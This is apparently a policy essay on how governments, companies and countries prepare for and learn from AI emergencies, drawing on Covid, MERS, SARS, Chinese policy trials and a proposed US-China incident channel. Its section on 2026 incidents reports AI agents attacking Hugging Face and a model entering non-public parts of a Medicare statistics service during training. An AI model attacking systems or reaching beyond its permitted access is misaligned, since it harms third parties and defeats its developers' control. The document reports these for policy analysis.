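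Because participants were randomly assigned to see the information, the experiment is the strongest causal evidence that fear makes people accept limits on their rights. The finding could well apply to AI, since the mechanism depends on fear rather than on anything specific to viruses. If an official showed the public a chart of an AI system spreading through computer networks, the reaction would probably be similar. The information in the experiment was accurate, but a frightening chart could have the same effect even if it was wrong.

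The effect of perceived risk on people's willingness to give up rights may not fade with time. In a working paper, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) found that this willingness changed during the pandemic, but that how strongly it depended on perceived risk stayed roughly constant. If that also held in an AI emergency, the public would want its rights back when it felt safe, and a leader who wanted to keep emergency powers would have a reason to keep people afraid.

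### What Americans think about AI and government

If fear of AI affects people the way fear of Covid did, the six in ten American adults who told pollsters that AI might destroy humanity would be more willing than others to give up rights in an AI emergency.

Public trust in the people who would manage AI's dangers is low. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The AI incidents of 2026 may have since changed opinions of both.

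If the two polls still described the same public, at least 22 percent of adults would fear AI and also distrust the government to regulate it, because 60 percent and 62 percent add up to 122 percent. These people might want somebody to act but doubt the official who did. In 2020 they could see ambulances and full hospitals for themselves, but few people could check a claim that an AI model was escaping its developer's control. Early findings from an independent technical body would help convince them, especially if some of its members were known critics of the government.

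## Whether institutions learn from emergencies

A government that handles one AI emergency badly might handle the next one better, but the people who saw what went wrong may have left by then. Institutional learning is a change in an organisation's rules, skills or structure that lasts after the staff who worked through the event have left. If an agency loses a fifth of its staff every year, about a third of those who worked through a crisis will still be there after five years, and about 2 percent after seventeen. An AI agency might lose staff to companies even faster.

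In *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy studied how emergency responders try to learn from disasters. They found that lessons are fairly easy to identify but tend to stay "isolated and perishable" instead of becoming part of how an organisation works.

### How an emergency helps and hinders learning

An emergency removes several obstacles to reform at once. Ministers notice a weakness that specialists may have complained about for years, money becomes available, and people who normally block changes find it harder to object. Emergency powers can suspend some of their vetoes, so a government can try a new arrangement within days.

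Emergency conditions make it hard to find out which measures worked. Officials may keep the records secret, and those who fear blame have a reason to leave things out of them. A national order also leaves no unrestricted systems for comparison. Suppose a type of AI system causes an average of 20 security incidents a week, and a government restricts all such systems after a week with 40. If the increase was due to chance, the next week will probably have about 20 incidents even if the order did nothing. Restricting a random half of the systems would allow a comparison, but few ministers would want to explain to the public why they left the other half running.

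The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, describes five ways in which governments respond to disasters:

- They change policy at once with little or no analysis. His example is the Patriot Act.
- They publish an incomplete report that states the obvious or protects officials, as he thinks the White House did after Hurricane Katrina.
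- They investigate and also change policy, but the changes have little to do with the findings. The US government launched the Department of Homeland Security two days before it established the commission on the 2001 attacks.
- They investigate thoroughly and then change nothing, because of cost, delay or opposition.
- They investigate thoroughly and act on the findings. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, an investigation board's report led NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely and to protect the wings from falling foam.

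Birkland calls the reports from the first three responses "fantasy learning documents", because officials produce them mainly for show. Disasters also give people a chance to promote solutions they already wanted. He thinks real learning is uncommon, though he doesn't count how often each response occurs.

In his ideal sequence, the investigation comes before the reform, but a quick reform can also work if the failure is obvious. South Korea rewrote its disease law in 2015 almost as fast as Congress passed the Patriot Act, and the Korean law proved useful five years later.

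### South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom

In May 2015 a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) to South Korea. The disease spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 36, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*. *Infectious disease-related laws* reports that the country's official list of infectious diseases didn't yet include MERS, and that state auditors found officials had begun investigating too late and stopped too early.

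The South Korean parliament's amended law took effect on 6 July, less than seven weeks after doctors confirmed the first case. It required at least 30 investigators at the health ministry, and at least two in each province or major city, to trace how diseases spread, according to *Strengthening epidemiologic investigation of infectious diseases in Korea*. The government had at first refused to name the affected hospitals, so the reforms also required it to publish where patients had been.

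Soon after Covid arrived in 2020, South Korea could test more than 20,000 people a day. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026) describes how the law then changed. Parliament raised the number of investigators at the ministry from 30 to 100 and made the disease control agency independent. It also restricted the information that officials could publish about patients and required them to delete it once it had served its purpose. These privacy rules corrected an excess of the earlier round of reforms. Shin and Ki's account may be generous, because the three experts who classified the laws had played important roles in the government and parliamentary work behind them.

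South Korea's success against Covid is weak evidence of institutional learning in the strict sense, since MERS had struck only five years earlier and many of the same people were probably still in their jobs. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* suggests that painful memories of MERS also made the public more willing to follow health advice. Those memories might have faded if Covid had arrived in 2035.

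Taiwan is a better test because its outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), in 2003, came seventeen years before Covid. During SARS, some infected travellers hid where they had been to avoid quarantine, according to *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread*. In 2020 Taiwan linked its immigration and health insurance records so that doctors could see a patient's recent travel. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* reports that officials began screening passengers from Wuhan before New Year and quickly updated procedures from 2003, such as temperature checks at airports. By 30 November 2020, Taiwan had reported only 679 cases and seven deaths.

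Taiwan had built some of this before SARS. *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* recounts that Taiwan had already passed its Communicable Disease Control Act and merged several bodies into one disease agency in 1999. In *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*, Lin, Wu and Wu (2020) describe the same act as the legal basis for the Covid response, including central command. SARS therefore led Taiwan to improve an institution it already had, as advocates of early preparation would expect.

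Creating an agency after one emergency doesn't guarantee success in the next. Canada also had a deadly SARS outbreak and created a national public health agency in 2004 because of it, yet about 12,000 people there had died of Covid by the end of November 2020. The comparison with Taiwan is unfair to Canada, because Taiwan is an island and could control its borders more easily, but it does show that a few success stories are weak evidence.

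The United Kingdom rehearsed for a pandemic in 2016, with one exercise on MERS and another, called Cygnus, on influenza. The country's Covid inquiry found in 2024 that the government hadn't acted on enough of what it learned from such exercises. Officials had completed only eight of the 22 Cygnus recommendations when Covid arrived, partly because they had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The government didn't publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, so outsiders had little chance to press for the remaining recommendations.

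The UK had also prepared mainly for the wrong disease. Pandemic influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and its plans didn't allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. In 2026 the government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and had a team challenge the results for the first time.

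An institution can learn too narrowly from an emergency. The United States and South Korea both authorised Covid test kits under emergency rules on 4 February 2020, but South Korea tested on a far larger scale. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, traces the difference to the emergencies that prompted each country's rules. The United States wrote its rules after the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, mainly to distribute vaccines and drugs after an attack, while South Korea designed its rules after MERS, mainly for testing. The United States was quicker than South Korea to authorise Covid vaccines.

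If the first serious AI emergency is a cyberattack, a government might respond by hiring network specialists and writing rules for hospitals and power companies. It could then face a loss-of-control incident with hardly anyone able to examine the AI system involved. Capability-based planning, which prepares for many kinds of crisis at once, could help avoid this. In their pilot of the method, Mengesha and colleagues judged that existing institutions would cope better with AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks than with loss of control. However, they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and give the results little weight.

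### Policy trials in China

A government can also learn without a disaster, by trying a policy in a few places before adopting it everywhere. China has done this on a scale few countries can match. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace 633 trials that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. About 54 percent of the policies became national, and most of the others stopped without formal cancellation.

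China's official guidance calls for trial sites that represent the country fairly. To check whether they did, Wang and Yang compared economic output per person in the places that joined each trial with output in the places that didn't, using figures from the year before it began. Their measure was

t = (Y₁ − Y₀) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where Y₁ and Y₀ are average output per person inside and outside the trial, s₁ and s₀ measure how much places vary within each group, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of places. A value near zero means that the sites resemble the rest. The sites were richer on average in about 81 percent of the trials. In about half of all trials, the difference between the two groups was larger than chance would easily explain.

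Political incentives accounted for nearly half of this bias. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were about 22 percent more likely to win promotion, and ambitious leaders joined more trials. Ministers also gave about 29 percent more trials to provinces where they used to work.

Once a trial began, local governments spent about 5 percent more on that policy area. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the policy and the extra spending, but other places didn't increase their spending when the policy became national.

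The central government didn't fully correct for any of this. Wang and Yang looked at counties that received unexpected income from land sales during a policy trial. This income had nothing to do with whether the policy worked, but if it doubled a county's land income, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. On average, the policies' effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller outside the trial sites.

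These figures come from the 2021 working paper, but Wang and Yang reached the same three main conclusions in the version they published in 2025. They didn't estimate how China would have fared without the trials. Even biased trials may have prevented some serious national mistakes, since 46 percent of the policies tested were never adopted nationally.

An AI agency could easily repeat the error by testing an incident-reporting rule on volunteers. The companies with the best security teams would probably join and assign extra staff while officials were watching, so the rule would look easier to follow than it was. In China, test sites were more representative when the central government assigned them than when local governments volunteered, so an agency would do better to choose the companies itself.

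### How local governments learn from one another

Local governments can also copy what works elsewhere without waiting for the central government to judge it. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, tracked 115,679 policy keywords in 3.7 million Chinese documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80 percent of new policy ideas began with local governments. Two thirds of those spread to several other prefectures (the level of government below the province) within three years, and the central government eventually adopted nearly a quarter.

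Some of this copying owed more to officials promoting their own policies than to other places learning what worked. When the official who had created a policy left, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by about 40 percent. If those places had been copying the policy because it worked, the official's departure shouldn't have mattered so much. Prefectures whose leaders were rivals for promotion were also less likely to learn from each other.

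After 2013 China became more centralised, and its local governments became twice as likely to copy central instructions word for word. A central directive reached almost three times as many prefectures. But central industrial policies suited local industries 18 to 22 percent less well, and some provinces built wind farms where there was little wind. Luo and colleagues estimate that the economic costs of centralisation were more than four times its benefits. Their estimate covers industrial policy, where local conditions matter a great deal. An order to stop a dangerous model may need to be the same everywhere, but plans for keeping hospitals open without that model should probably vary from place to place.

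Some evidence suggests that democracies learn this way too. The political scientist Craig Volden found that US states were more likely to copy children's health insurance policies from states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. Wang and Yang also cite research finding that the states leading policy innovation were only slightly unrepresentative, unlike China's trial sites. But each state has a reason to let others do the experimenting, so a federal system may produce too few trials, whereas competition for promotion may have produced too many in China.

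### Whether AI failures are less visible in capable states

Capable administrations might hinder learning if they handle failures so smoothly that nobody outside notices them. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, calls this a "paradox of competence". The paper's title refers to imperial China, where officials who decided which documents reached the emperor could shape decisions that were formally his. Niu thinks AI systems that select records and draft recommendations could take over this role.

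To see whether the idea was plausible, Niu studied ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, with 80 observations of one country in one year. In simplified form, the main equation is

V = α + βD + δT + ε

where V is 1 if the AI Incident Database recorded at least one incident in that country and year, and 0 if it recorded none. The database relies on public sources such as news reports. D is the country's score for online public services in the previous year, on a United Nations scale from 0 to 1. T is the year, and α is a separate constant for each country, so the equation compares each country with itself over time.

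Niu's estimate of β was about −1, so a country whose online services score rose by 0.1 was about 10 percentage points less likely to have a recorded incident. But with only ten countries, the 95 percent range for that change runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1. A second method gave a statistically significant result, but it used only six countries because it excludes any country where V never changed. Online services had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per million people.

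Niu calls the study a plausibility probe, meaning a first check on whether an idea deserves a proper test. The study's main limitation is that a country with a clean record may be safe or may be concealing its failures. If the press reports half of one country's 40 AI failures and a fifth of another's 100, both countries will have 20 recorded incidents.

The data are also poorly suited to testing the theory. A high score for online services means that people can, for example, file their taxes on a website. It doesn't measure whether the government uses AI or how it handles AI failures. Many incidents in the database involve private companies, and a ministry with good online services can't easily keep those out of the news. The United Nations publishes the score only every two years, so the 80 observations contain fewer than 80 separate scores.

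Niu supports the argument with two cases from highly digitised countries. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically demanded money from welfare recipients and left them to prove that they didn't owe it. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. In both countries the harm built up for years before it became a national scandal. These cases show that a capable state can overlook serious failures for a long time. We can't tell from them how often that happens, because we know only about the failures that eventually came out.

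Researchers could better test Niu's hypothesis by auditing a random sample of government AI systems in several countries and comparing the failures they find with those already public. If the share of failures that had not been made public were larger in more capable states, the hypothesis would have much stronger support. Rules requiring companies and agencies to disclose AI incidents would also make researchers less dependent on the press.

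### Which rules help institutions learn

Some evidence supports mandatory inquiries, but mainly when somebody has to act on the findings. The Columbia board changed how NASA inspected its shuttles, while the UK's exercises produced sensible recommendations that officials didn't finish carrying out. One remedy is to require a response by a deadline. In the United States, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to respond formally to a recommendation from the independent board that investigates transport accidents. California's proposed inquiry after every AI shutdown order would be more useful with a similar deadline and with investigators from outside the office that manages emergencies.

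Sunset clauses, such as those in the Patriot Act, make legislators decide whether to keep a power, but there is much less evidence that they make legislators learn anything. A legislature could require an independent report a month before each power expires, so members would at least have new evidence when they voted. This seems worth trying, though it would work badly if the agency using the power also wrote the report.

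The case for publishing data is stronger, because without it outsiders can't check what a government believes it has learned. Researchers could compare national responses to Covid only because governments reported cases and deaths, and Niu's study is weak largely because no equivalent data exists for AI. South Korea's experience suggests that a disclosure law should also specify what officials must leave out and when they must delete data. An AI agency could publish the type and date of each failure and the response to it, without giving attackers the details they would need to reproduce the failure.

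The best evidence from South Korea and Taiwan concerns the permanent staff and written procedures that were in place before the next outbreak began. A law that sets a minimum number of AI investigators would make it harder for a later government to cut the team quietly once public interest had faded. The law couldn't ensure that the investigators were competent, so they would also need regular exercises, including some on dangers quite unlike those in the last emergency.

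## Coordination between governments, companies and countries

Even well-trained investigators can do little about a danger they don't know about. The warning may have to come from a company or a foreign government, and several authorities may then have to coordinate their responses. One authority can give the others orders, or they can all follow a procedure they agreed on in advance.

A central order works better than letting each region decide for itself when one region's decision affects its neighbours. Suppose that closing bars and schools does a region 8 units of harm but prevents 6 units there and 5 next door. A region considering only itself would keep them open, but if a central government orders two such neighbours to close theirs, each is 3 units better off.

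Now suppose the second region has hardly any infections, so closing it would prevent only 1 unit of harm there and 1 in the first region. An order that covers both regions gains 3 units from the first closure and loses 6 from the second. If the regions had instead agreed that each would close whenever its own infections passed a certain level, only the first would close, for a gain of 3 units.

### Federal and unitary responses to Covid

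In the United States, stay-at-home orders during the COVID-19 pandemic had large effects on neighbouring states. *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19* (Holtz et al., 2020) combined data on local orders with movement data from more than 27 million mobile devices. When a third of the states most closely connected to a given state issued orders, movement in that state fell about as much as when it issued its own.

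A unitary state, where the central government has final authority over the regions, can act everywhere at once. *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences?* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2022) compared how European governments responded to COVID-19 in early 2020. More centralised countries acted faster and more decisively. Countries with more effective governments and more social trust were slower, perhaps because confidence in their own capacity made them complacent. The study measures how soon governments acted but doesn't measure how many people survived, and Europe has too few countries to separate the effect of centralisation from the effects of other traits that centralised countries share.

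Individual cases fit the pattern loosely. Most German states closed their schools on 16 March 2020, the same day as France, one of Europe's most centralised countries. Schools in England stayed open until 20 March.

Federal countries had more trouble with supplies. American states bid against one another for masks and ventilators, and the federal government bid against them all. New York's governor said the state was paying $7 for masks that used to cost 85 cents. Higher bids couldn't produce more ventilators within days, so they mainly determined who got them. A central buyer can also move ventilators between states. If one state needs 1,000 in April and another needs 1,000 in May, the same 1,000 can serve both, but the states need 2,000 if each keeps its own.

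Joint buying can also be slower than buying alone. EU countries bought Covid vaccines together, which prevented a bidding war among them but took longer to arrange. By the end of March 2021 the United Kingdom, which bought its own, had given about three times as many doses per person as the EU.

After an AI-assisted cyberattack, hospitals, banks and cities might compete for the few specialists who could repair their systems. Negotiating who gets help first could take weeks, so a government would have to agree on the order of priority beforehand or impose it.

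Unitary countries also had conflicts over authority. In October 2020 British ministers argued for days with the mayor of Greater Manchester over compensation for closed businesses, then imposed restrictions without a deal. In Brazil, a federal country, the supreme court ruled that states and cities could impose their own restrictions. Giving the national government sole authority there would not have helped, because President Jair Bolsonaro opposed restrictions.

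Switzerland had settled much of this in advance. Its epidemics law defines three levels of situation, and the federal government gains power over the cantons at each one. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government moved to the highest level on 16 March 2020 and stepped down on 19 June. The procedure worked well in the spring. In the autumn, the cantons were again responsible for most measures and many hesitated, and the second wave killed far more people than the first.

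Germany later adopted a rule like the one in the example above. For months, state leaders had agreed on restrictions and then applied them differently. In April 2021, parliament passed a law that automatically imposed restrictions in any district where weekly infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days. The rule expired at the end of June.

### How a WHO emergency declaration works

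No world government can impose such a rule on countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 members when Covid began. The procedure has four steps:

1. A government that detects a worrying outbreak has 48 hours to assess it. The treaty asks whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it.
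2. If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also follow up unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them.
3. The WHO's director-general consults outside experts and the country concerned, and then decides.
4. The director-general issues recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed.

The WHO's recommendations aren't binding. A country that goes further, for example by refusing entry to travellers, must give the WHO its reasons but faces no penalty.

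Many countries go further than the WHO recommends. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) found that 58 countries exceeded or disregarded the WHO's advice during the West African outbreak, and that 43 of these barred foreigners who had recently been in an affected country. During Covid, governments ignored the advice against travel bans and were slow to do what the WHO did recommend. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, but an independent panel later called February a lost month because so many governments waited.

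Ignoring advice against travel restrictions isn't always a mistake, because a delay of a few weeks is valuable to a government that uses the time. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak*, Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) estimated that the travel ban around Wuhan delayed the epidemic inside China by only three to five days, but cut the number of cases reaching other countries by almost 80 percent until mid-February.

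Travel bans punish countries for reporting outbreaks and new variants. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within two days several countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. A government that expects this has a reason not to report the next outbreak or variant. The same could happen with AI if a country reported that one of its models had behaved dangerously and other countries responded by banning all of that country's models. Countries could reduce the problem by agreeing to respond to a prompt report with nothing harsher than a short, targeted suspension, though a frightened government might break the agreement.

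### When international emergency powers last

During crises, international bodies sometimes take powers that their members never gave them. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argues that whether these powers last depends on a public argument after the crisis, in which defenders call the measures necessary and critics call them excessive. The powers tend to become permanent if they look proportionate to the danger, but the body has to scale them back if critics can show that they weren't.

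During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the WHO warned travellers away from affected places and publicly criticised China for withholding information, although its rules didn't clearly allow either. The outbreak ended within months, governments were impressed, and the 2005 version of the regulations gave the WHO much of the authority it had assumed. In 2009 it declared a swine flu pandemic that turned out milder than many had feared. Governments had bought vaccines they didn't need, and the WHO had kept its advisers' names secret, even though some of them had links to drug companies. It then became more cautious, and in 2014 it took more than four months after learning of the Ebola outbreak to declare an emergency.

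The United Nations Security Council ordered countries to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists without giving them a hearing. In 2008, after a legal challenge, the EU's highest court struck down the European measures that carried out one of these orders. The Council partly retreated the next year by creating an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the sanctions list.

Kreuder-Sonnen's theory fits these cases, but it is hard to use for prediction because people judge with hindsight whether a measure was proportionate. If an international AI agency prevented a disaster by ordering a shutdown, it might look as if it had overreacted, and its members might take away the power that had protected them. Publishing its evidence soon afterwards would help people judge whether the order was justified.

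### Who told whom in the 2026 AI incidents

No international agency had to be told about either of the two best-known AI incidents of 2026. In one of them, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them. It told the public in late July. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports on 26 August.

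Hugging Face, the victim, went public four days before the developer traced the attack to its own agents. California's 15-day reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened that gap, because the 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident. It might have been better for Hugging Face to alert an agency, which could then ask every frontier developer within the hour to check whether its systems were involved.

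The other incident happened earlier but became public later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of a service that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, in June during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individuals. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* places the Australian government's statement after the reports about Hugging Face. Neither article gives the dates when OpenAI discovered the intrusion or told Australian officials, which matter most for judging how well reporting worked.

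Australia was responsible for the data but couldn't order an American company to stop a test, while the United States could regulate the company but hadn't suffered the intrusion. Sweden was in a position like Australia's in 1986, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union had told other countries about it. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty that requires prompt notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

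### Chatham House's proposals

Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that a crisis usually speeds up the use of existing institutions and seldom creates new ones. Its examples are the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid. In 2008 finance ministries and central banks used extraordinary powers, but they also had staff, data and established contacts abroad. During Covid the WHO had no means of enforcement, and governments blamed one another.

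The response to WannaCry shows how much experts can do without anyone in command. The malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and an independent researcher, not a government, stopped it spreading that evening. But some British hospital trusts, which needed timely information more than orders, shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them early enough.

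For AI, Chatham House recommends preparing several things before a crisis:

- draft agreements with the main duties already settled and parts that governments can adapt to the event
- "red lines", or unacceptable risks, that would set off agreed steps such as reporting a threat
- private channels between governments, and emergency contacts between companies and officials
- teams of technical experts from allied countries who can help diagnose an incident
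- national emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny

The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration, is a good example of a ready-made agreement because a draft had existed for years before enough governments were willing to sign.

Three crises can't prove much, particularly as Chatham House chose them for their differences. Its conclusions are also discouraging about AI, because it thinks cooperation is most likely when a crisis harms all major powers equally and has a clear cause. An AI incident might well hurt one country through a model built in another, and governments might dispute the cause for months, as they did with the origin of Covid. An early draft is therefore more useful, since governments would find it even harder to agree on wording while accusing each other. Teams drawn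 from allies are realistic for the same reason, but they would leave out China.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

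*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. The American text refers throughout to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. Because of this difference, officials could one day disagree about whether a fairly ordinary AI agent is covered.

By mid-November the channel was still mostly an intention. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the governments had agreed to set up a direct way to alert each other (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's account of the meeting included a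 promise of more cooperation on AI (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

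Experts interviewed by VOA disagreed about what should set off an alert. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the intrusion into Australia's Medicare service had happened in China, it would have required a call to Beijing under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

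The WHO's four questions offer a compromise. For AI, the questions could be whether an incident caused serious harm, whether the system behaved unexpectedly, whether it reached computers abroad, and whether another government might mistake the incident for an attack. At least two yes answers would require an alert. The Medicare incident would qualify because the behaviour was presumably unexpected and the computers were abroad. This low threshold would produce many minor alerts, but technical staff could handle those and pass only the most serious alerts to political leaders.

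Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a law requiring its own companies to report incidents. Without one, the official who answers the hotline may know less about an incident than newspapers have already reported. China and the United States would also have to trust each other with sensitive information, since a detailed report could expose a weakness in the reporting country's models.

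Military contacts between the United States and China show how easily such arrangements lapse. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, the two countries' regular talks on safety at sea stopped until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. This supports the advice in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking first. Regular contact between technical staff might attract less political attention than a call between ministers, and so be more likely to survive a quarrel.

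### What orders and agreements can each do

Suppose an AI system run by a company in one country starts attacking hospitals in another. The hospitals have to tell their government, which has to tell the other government, which has to identify the company. The company then has to confirm that the system is its own, and somebody has to stop it. If people improvise and each of these five steps takes a day, the response takes five days. If the harm doubles every two days, it grows more than fivefold in that time. With an agreed procedure that cuts each of the first four steps to two hours, and an emergency power that makes the last one immediate, the response takes eight hours and the harm grows by about 12%.

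| | Time until the system stops | Growth in harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 5 days | 5.7 times |
| **Emergency power only** | 4 days | 4.0 times |
| **Agreed procedure only** | 32 hours | 1.6 times |
| **Both** | 8 hours | 1.1 times |

In this example, the procedure helps more than an emergency decree would, because most of the delay comes before anyone knows whom to give orders to. The procedure also does two things that a decree can't do quickly. It gets information from people the victim's government can't command, and it gives both governments a shared description of the event, so they are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

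The result changes if the company refuses to cooperate. If it contested the request for ten days, the harm would grow about 36-fold even with a perfect reporting procedure, and only a government with power over the company could prevent that. Command is also better for dividing scarce supplies and for handling dangers that nobody thought to include in an agreement.

Countries could agree in advance which emergency orders each will give at home. The United States might promise to suspend a model within hours if Australia presented evidence, meeting an agreed standard, that the model was attacking Australian hospitals, and Australia would promise the same in return. American officials would need a domestic shutdown power to keep the promise. The promise would be least reliable when a government valued the system too highly to stop it, for example because it gave its army an advantage. The other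 country could then threaten retaliation or try to disable the system on its own, and a working hotline would at least let it tell the first government which it intended before acting.

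## Do strong institutions shape outcomes over generations?

A government may set up a hotline or an inspectorate decades before anyone badly needs it. People who want to build institutions early are counting on the benefits to last that long. Some economists argue that a well-run state can affect people's incomes and habits centuries after it has disappeared.

It is hard to test whether strong institutions shape outcomes over generations, because countries that have them tend to have other advantages. Denmark has stronger institutions than Chad and is richer, but the two also differ in climate, neighbours and history, and researchers cannot assign institutions to countries at random.

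### How a border can serve as an experiment

Some researchers therefore look for former borders that divided similar people between two states. If people on the two sides now live under the same laws but still behave differently, the old states may be the reason.

Comparing only the averages on each side of a border can mislead. Suppose a port in the east makes incomes in a region rise steadily from west to east, by 1 unit per kilometre. Households are spread evenly over 25 kilometres on each side of an old border that never had any effect. The average eastern household lives 25 kilometres further east than the average western one, so it is 25 units richer.

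A regression discontinuity design avoids this mistake. It fits a trend on each side of the border and compares the two trends at the border, where the gap in this example is zero. If the old eastern state had added 30 units to incomes, the trend would jump by 30 units there.

The jump in outcomes at the old border measures the old state's effect only if the two sides were alike before the border existed and the most productive people didn't later move to one side. The first condition fails if rulers drew the border around the better land. Researchers can look for signs of these problems but can rarely rule them out, because the records are old.

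### Villages on either side of Dai Viet's border

Dell, Lane and Querubin (2018), in *The Historical State, Local Collective Action, and Economic Development in Vietnam*, used this design in southern Vietnam. Dai Viet, a northern state modelled on China, governed through villages. It set each village a quota of taxes and soldiers, and the village decided who paid and who served. Male villagers elected a council, which also kept registers of people and property and managed public works. The neighbouring Khmer (Cambodian) empire relied on personal ties instead. Peasants paid tribute to a landowning patron, who passed some of it to a more powerful patron.

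In 1698 Dai Viet organised a former Khmer province, around what is now Ho Chi Minh City, into villages like its own. It didn't do the same in the area just to the west until the early nineteenth century, a few decades before the French arrived. Chance had a lot to do with where the border between the two areas fell. In 1622 a Cambodian king let a Vietnamese ruler collect taxes in two river settlements for five years in exchange for help in a war against Thailand, and the Vietnamese kept control afterwards. Power struggles in both countries then delayed further expansion, although Vietnamese and Chinese settlers kept moving west.

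In simplified form, the equation is

ln C = α + γD + f(location) + controls + ε

where C is a household's consumption, D is 1 on the Dai Viet side and 0 on the other, and f is a smooth trend across the map. The controls include distance from Ho Chi Minh City. The main estimates use villages within 25 kilometres of the border and surveys from 2002 to 2012.

Consumption was about a third higher on the Dai Viet side, and adults there had almost a year more schooling. Household incomes were already about 24 percent higher in the early 1970s.

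Since the nineteenth century, France, South Vietnam and communist Vietnam have each governed both sides of the old Dai Viet boundary under the same formal institutions. Dell and colleagues think that habits of cooperation outlived the state that had required them. Their best evidence is a set of reports that American and South Vietnamese officials compiled on nearly all of South Vietnam's 18,000 hamlets between 1969 and 1973. Households on the Dai Viet side were 26 percentage points more likely to take part in civic organisations, compared with an average participation rate of 37 percent. Village governments on that side were also better at collecting taxes and providing medical care. But services run by the province were no better, and people on the Dai Viet side had a lower opinion of the national government.

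The result hardly changes when Ho Chi Minh City is excluded, and the two sides are equally suited to growing rice. Dell and colleagues found no similar jump at other provincial boundaries in the area. The main doubt is whether the two sides were equally prosperous before 1698, which nobody can check because the Khmer state kept no local records. Dell and colleagues reply that the whole area was poor, and that three centuries of war would probably have wiped out any early lead in wealth.

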